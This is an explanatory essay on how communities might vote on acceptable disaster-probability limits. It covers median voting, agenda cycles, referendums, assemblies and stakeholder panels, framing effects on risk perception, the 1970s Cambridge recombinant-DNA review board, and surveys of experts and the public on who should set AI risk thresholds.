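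The median also stays the same whichever units the ballot uses. Suppose the councillors write down the average number of years between disasters instead of a yearly probability. Ana writes 100, Carla writes 100,000 and Eva writes infinity. Nobody has changed their mind, but the mean is now infinite, so the store stays closed. The median is still Carla's answer.

Some voters may not have single-peaked preferences. A shopkeeper might want either a loose limit, which brings cheap fertiliser, or a total ban, because a middling limit would leave the town with both some danger and expensive fertiliser. If enough people think like this, the median limit can lose to another option.

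### Why the mean rewards exaggeration

Under the mean, Ana could vote "1", accepting that a disaster is certain every year, and the limit would jump to 20% a year, or one disaster every five years on average. The stricter councillors could do little to offset this, because nobody can vote for a probability below zero. Even if Ana kept her original vote and Ben lowered his from 1 in 10,000 to zero, the mean would still be about 1 in 499.

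Voters gain nothing by exaggerating when the median vote sets the limit. If Ana writes "1" and Dev writes zero, the limit is still 1 in 100,000. Dev could change it only by voting for a looser limit than Carla's, which would move the result away from what he wants. A voting rule is strategy-proof when no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their view.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the strategy-proof rules that are efficient and treat voters alike, when voters have single-peaked preferences and report only their favourite value. A rule is efficient if it never picks a result when another would suit some voters better and none worse. Each rule he identified takes the median of the voters' reports and some fixed ballots, which are votes set in advance as part of the rule. There must be fewer fixed ballots than voters, so the council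 could add up to four.

| Fixed ballots | Limit | What the rule means |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | A simple majority decides |
| Two at zero | 1 in 1,000,000 | Four of the five must accept the limit |
| Four at zero | Zero | All five must accept the limit |
| Two at 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Four of the five must agree before the limit gets any stricter |
| Four at 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | The council can leave this figure only if all five want to move the same way |

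Fixed ballots are another way of describing a supermajority. This shows that supermajority rules, and even unanimity, are strategy-proof when people vote on a number. The difficulty is choosing where to put the fixed ballots. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) cites a result that evenly spaced fixed ballots make the outcome proportional to each side's support when people divide a budget. If the council copied this with ballots at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the limit would be Ana's 1 in 100, because all five councillors voted for less than 20%.

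People can still vote unwisely under a strategy-proof rule, and the rule gives no weight to how strongly they feel. The median is the same whether Ana wants 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and whether Eva would be mildly annoyed by the store or is too worried about it to sleep.

### When duties are on the ballot too

The town also has to decide what operators must do. Suppose residents form three groups of equal size. Dockworkers want a loose limit and moderate duties. Shopkeepers want a fairly strict limit but light duties, because evacuation drills close their shops. Parents care most about containment walls and drills. The groups rank three packages as follows.

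| Package | Dockworkers | Shopkeepers | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 in 10,000 with heavy duties | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B: 1 in 100,000 with light duties | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C: 1 in 1,000,000 with heavy duties | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A beats B by two groups to one, B beats C and C beats A. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. If the council compares A with B first and puts the winner against C, the town gets C. If it starts with B and C, the town gets A, and if it starts with A and C, the town gets B. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

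McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that the problem is usually much worse when people vote on several things at once. A series of majority votes can lead from almost any package to almost any other. In principle, a clever chair could take the town from a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 with heavy duties to a limit of 1 in 100 with no duties, winning a majority at every step.

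Political scientists disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) accept that one person who controls the agenda can almost always get the outcome they want, but look for limits on that power. In a later article, Grofman calls claims about the instability of majority rule "much exaggerated" and denies that they justify letting judges correct the choices of elected representatives. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections.

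*Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) examines one remedy, which is to vote on one dimension at a time. The town could adopt the median voter's preferred limit and then choose the duties the same way. This works well if people's views on duties do not depend on the limit. But a parent who would accept a looser limit in exchange for a second containment wall would have to vote on the limit before knowing whether voters will approve the wall.

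The town could also require a supermajority to replace one package with another. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which a 64% majority rule leaves at least one package that no alternative can beat. Roughly, people's views have to cluster around a centre. The port town's three separate camps don't fit that condition, and each package in the example loses to another by 67% to 33%, so a 64% rule would not stop the cycle.

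### Who casts the votes

A referendum gives a limit the widest consent, which is valuable when the decision could kill voters. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and the plant never ran. However, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents may have voted against him rather than the plant. Voters in a large referendum also have little reason to spend weeks studying the evidence, because one vote almost never changes the result. And a yes-or-no question can't reveal the median of voters' preferred limits, though a ballot listing several limits could.

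Legislators have more time and staff than voters to study the question, and can weigh the limit against the cost of the duties. Voters can also remove legislators from office, a check that a referendum lacks. But legislators face re-election within a few years, probably long before a lax limit causes any visible harm, and companies that want a looser limit can lobby them every week.

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of residents hears evidence, discusses it and makes a recommendation. Members can spend many days on the question and don't need to raise campaign money. The main weakness is that everyone else has to accept the judgement of people they did not choose. Chance also affects the result. With 100 members, the median of their initial views would fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the public's views about 95% of the time. If the public's preferred limits range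 over several powers of ten, two equally fair assemblies could choose limits that differ by a factor of ten or more. Larger assemblies reduce this error, but they cost more and leave each member less time to speak.

A stakeholder panel brings together groups with an interest in the decision. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes governing language models this way, with seven kinds of participant: technical practitioners, academics, elected representatives, civil society organisations, industry, affected communities and international partners. These groups would only be consulted on low-risk uses, but they would share binding decisions on high-risk uses and have veto power.

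Such a panel may notice problems that a random sample of residents would miss, such as how a safeguard fails in daily use. But whoever chooses the groups can largely determine the outcome. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that they have no clear method for identifying legitimate community representatives, and that their way of weighting stakeholders may not account for strategic manipulation. If each of the seven groups had an independent 10% chance of vetoing a proposal, at least one would veto it 52% of the time. This makes it hard to permit a dangerous model, but it could equally let the industry's representatives block a stricter limit.

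Finally, a legislature can delegate the choice to an agency, which can apply the same reasoning to many hazards and revise its figures as evidence improves. Under the certification scheme in *Bounding the Black Box*, the acceptable failure rate that officials chose would directly affect civil liability. A person injured by a certified system could cite the published figure in court. But most people could not name the officials who chose that figure, let alone vote them out. An agency may also grow too close to the industry it regulates, or have a duty to promote it, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did.

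Until a regulator sets limits for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to hold public consultations on their own limits and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A consultation can reveal objections that a company overlooked, but it is a poor substitute for a vote because the company still counts the responses and makes the decision.

A community can also combine these methods. An assembly could propose a limit and explain its reasons, the legislature could adopt or reject it, and an agency could work out the details. This gives assembly members time to learn about the issue and leaves the final choice to legislators, whom voters can remove. It would be slower than an agency acting alone, which is a drawback if developers release new models every few months.

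### How many votes, and whose count for more

| Voting rule | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Nobody has to calculate how much each voter has at stake | People in no danger can outvote those beside the store |
| Votes weighted by exposure | The people who could die have the most say | An argument about risk becomes an argument about voting power |
| Simple majority | Neither a strict nor a loose limit has an advantage | 51% of voters can impose a danger on the other 49% |
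| Supermajority | A new limit needs broad support and is likely to last | A minority can keep a bad limit in place |
| Local veto | No town has to host a danger that it rejects | One town can block something a whole country needs |

Weighting votes by exposure does not always make the limit stricter. If Eva lives beside the ammonia store and gets five votes, and the other councillors get one each, the weighted median is zero. If Ana lives there instead, and her family depends on jobs at the store, the same weights give a limit of 1 in 100. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* extends Moulin's results to voters with different weights, so unequal votes need not reward people for exaggerating their preferences. But residents would have a reason to exaggerate their exposure, and the analyst who maps where the gas could drift would in effect decide how many votes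 each resident gets.

The effect of a supermajority depends on which change it makes harder. If four of the five councillors must accept a limit before it takes effect, the result is 1 in 1,000,000. If the limit starts out loose and four must agree to each tightening, the result is 1 in 10,000, which permits a hundred times as much risk. For irreversible disasters, it makes sense to require broad agreement to loosen the limit but only a simple majority to tighten it. Someone who thinks delay also causes deaths, for example by postponing new medicines, could reasonably object.

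Local vetoes over nuclear waste sites have had mixed results. The Finnish municipality of Eurajoki could have refused an underground store for spent nuclear fuel, but its council accepted one in 2000. A town may find it easier to negotiate when it knows it can refuse. In 2002 the governor of Nevada vetoed a national waste store at Yucca Mountain. Congress overrode the veto within months, though political opposition later stalled the project.

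A local veto suits a hazard that stays in one place. If a disaster could reach everyone, every community would have a veto, which would produce the same result as requiring unanimity among the five councillors. A single community with Eva's view could ban the activity worldwide. That ban might be right for a technology likely to cause extinction, but the rule would let one community impose it however small the danger was.

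### Small probabilities on a ballot

All of these methods assume that voters can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000,000 well enough to prefer one. Several experiments give reason to doubt this.

In a vote on a threshold, the period over which a risk is stated could change the size of the majority. In a 1978 study of seat belts, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told one group that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and another group that the chance over a lifetime of driving was about 1 in 100. The two figures describe the same danger, because a lifetime includes roughly 40,000 trips. But 54% of the people who saw the single-trip figure favoured laws requiring car occupants to have protection, compared with 78% of those who saw the lifetime figure.

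Experts are also prone to such effects. In 2000, Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether a hospital should discharge a patient. When the report said that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% refused to discharge him. When it said that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one, 41% refused. The second wording may make readers picture 20 violent people, while most readers of the percentage think of one patient who will probably be harmless. Having specialists vote instead of the public would therefore not remove the problem.

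Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman tested insensitivity to scale in 2001 with a case much like the port town's. They described a chemical plant to separate groups of people and said the yearly risk of death for someone nearby was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. The groups rated the plant about equally dangerous, even though the risks differed by up to a factor of 100. People distinguished between the probabilities only when the researchers gave them fairly detailed comparisons with familiar situations, such as car accidents. If a ballot listed only fractions, voters would probably choose an acceptable one almost at random.

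People also respond to dread, the feeling that a danger is catastrophic and beyond their control. In a study Slovic and his colleagues published in 1979, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk experts ranked it 20th. The lay groups ranked it first even though they expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but they feared an exceptionally bad year.

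The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths closely, while the lay groups seemed to care about societal risk. A disaster probability threshold limits societal risk, so the lay rankings were not necessarily mistaken. Dread becomes a problem when it keeps voters from noticing differences in probability, such as when they fear a reactor and a far safer one equally.

A community can reduce these effects by printing each limit in more than one form. The port town's ballot could describe 1 in 100,000 a year as about 0.08% over an 80-year life, and list it beside familiar risks of similar size. The comparisons would still influence voters, since a risk looks smaller beside mountaineering than beside a train journey. The town could therefore print two versions of the ballot with different comparisons and hand them out at random. If the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 100, the council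 would know that the comparisons had affected the result more than the voters' own views had.

### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard University planned to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant-DNA research, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another. Scientists usually put the genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that an altered strain could escape and spread disease. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, the strictest. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory.

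The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings in June and July, where eminent scientists contradicted each other in front of the council and television cameras. Councillors could not tell who was right. In July they asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to halt all P3 and P4 work for three months, and later extended the moratorium.

The city manager then appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a philosopher of science. None of them worked in recombinant-DNA research. They met about twice a week for four months, visited laboratories, and questioned scientists from both sides for dozens of hours. At one session, supporters of the research debated opponents while the board listened like a jury.

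In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the city allow P3 research under stricter rules than the federal ones. Laboratories would have to train their staff to handle accidents and include a community representative on their safety committees. P3 experiments would have to use a weakened strain of the bacterium that was less likely to survive outside the laboratory. Laboratories would also have to test whether their strains resisted common antibiotics and check for escaped organisms, including in workers' bodies. A new city biohazards committee would oversee the work. The council made these recommendations law in February, seven months after the moratorium began, and banned P4 experiments.

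The board argued that the search for knowledge cannot justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept it. It then judged whether the safeguards were good enough. It never estimated the probability of an epidemic or stated how high a probability Cambridge would accept.

The case is good evidence that people without specialist training can understand a difficult scientific dispute if they have enough time and can question both sides. It also shows that a community can agree on what to do without stating a probability threshold. Most residents could form a view on whether laboratories should use a weakened strain, but a vote between limits of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 would have meant little to them without an estimate of the risk.

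Because the law contained no numerical limit, nobody could say whether Cambridge had treated the laboratories more strictly than its factories or roads. When later research suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared, the city had no limit to help it decide whether to relax the rules. A city official had picked the board's members, so they were not a random sample. Neighboring towns had no seats on the board, although an escaped bacterium could have spread to them.

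In 1981 Cambridge extended its rules to commercial laboratories, and it later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Some people credit the clear local rules with making companies and residents more comfortable. The universities and their graduates were probably a larger attraction, but the case suggests that public control does not inevitably drive research away.

### What AI experts want

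In September and October 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, worked with researchers at Oxford to run the largest survey on who should set thresholds for AI. They asked 166 experts how much they agreed with 98 statements. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

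| Who should set thresholds? | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts disagreed more strongly with leaving thresholds to companies alone than with any other statement in the survey. They also worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies playing down risks to stay under a limit (1.44). Their preferred option, a stakeholder panel, still included AI companies, along with governments, academics, civil society and affected people. The survey had no question about how such a panel should reach a decision. A panel that takes the median of its members' proposed limits could set a very different threshold from one that gives every member a veto.

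The experts wanted advice from academic institutions (1.43), civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). They gave less support to advice from the general public (0.66). Some participants doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much, but this concern applies more to measuring a risk than to deciding whether to accept it.

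The survey also asked what should justify a risk threshold. Expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost–benefit analysis (0.59) were almost equally popular. Revealed preferences, the risks people seem to accept when they drive or do other everyday things, averaged −0.02. One chart in the report labels this option "people's preferences", so the score could be misread as indifference to what the public wants. The survey did not ask about basing a threshold on a vote, a poll or a citizens' assembly, so it cannot show whether experts would support doing so.

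The organisers invited 379 people, and fewer than 130 answered the question on who should set thresholds. Most invitations went to an OECD network of policy experts, who may be more comfortable with panels than other people are. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it had no question on whether anyone should set them.

An open consultation alongside the survey drew only 45 participants. Twelve stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. Several participants were AI researchers or policy specialists, so the consultation did not measure public opinion either.

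### What the public has been asked about AI risk

Public surveys have usually asked how likely an AI catastrophe is, or whether governments should act to prevent one. The answers don't show what threshold people would set, since two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% can disagree about whether that risk is acceptable.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey conducted at Harvard in March 2026. Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They answered before and after a talk by Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and a follow-up conversation in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from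 the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its estimates do not represent the public's. The changes in those estimates are more informative. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers. An hour of discussion can change the estimates of the people who know least, which is a reason for an assembly to hear both sides at length before voting, as the Cambridge board did.

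A Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 came closer to asking what people would accept. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This suggests many Americans want a strict standard, but "proven safe" could mean a limit of zero to one respondent and 1 in a million to another. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and different wording might have produced a different majority.

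Neither survey asked people for the highest probability of an AI disaster they would accept. To find a median limit, a pollster would have to define the disaster, state the period and offer a range of probabilities alongside familiar risks. The answers would be more useful if respondents also saw the drawbacks of each limit, such as new medicines arriving several years later or a ban on models they already use.
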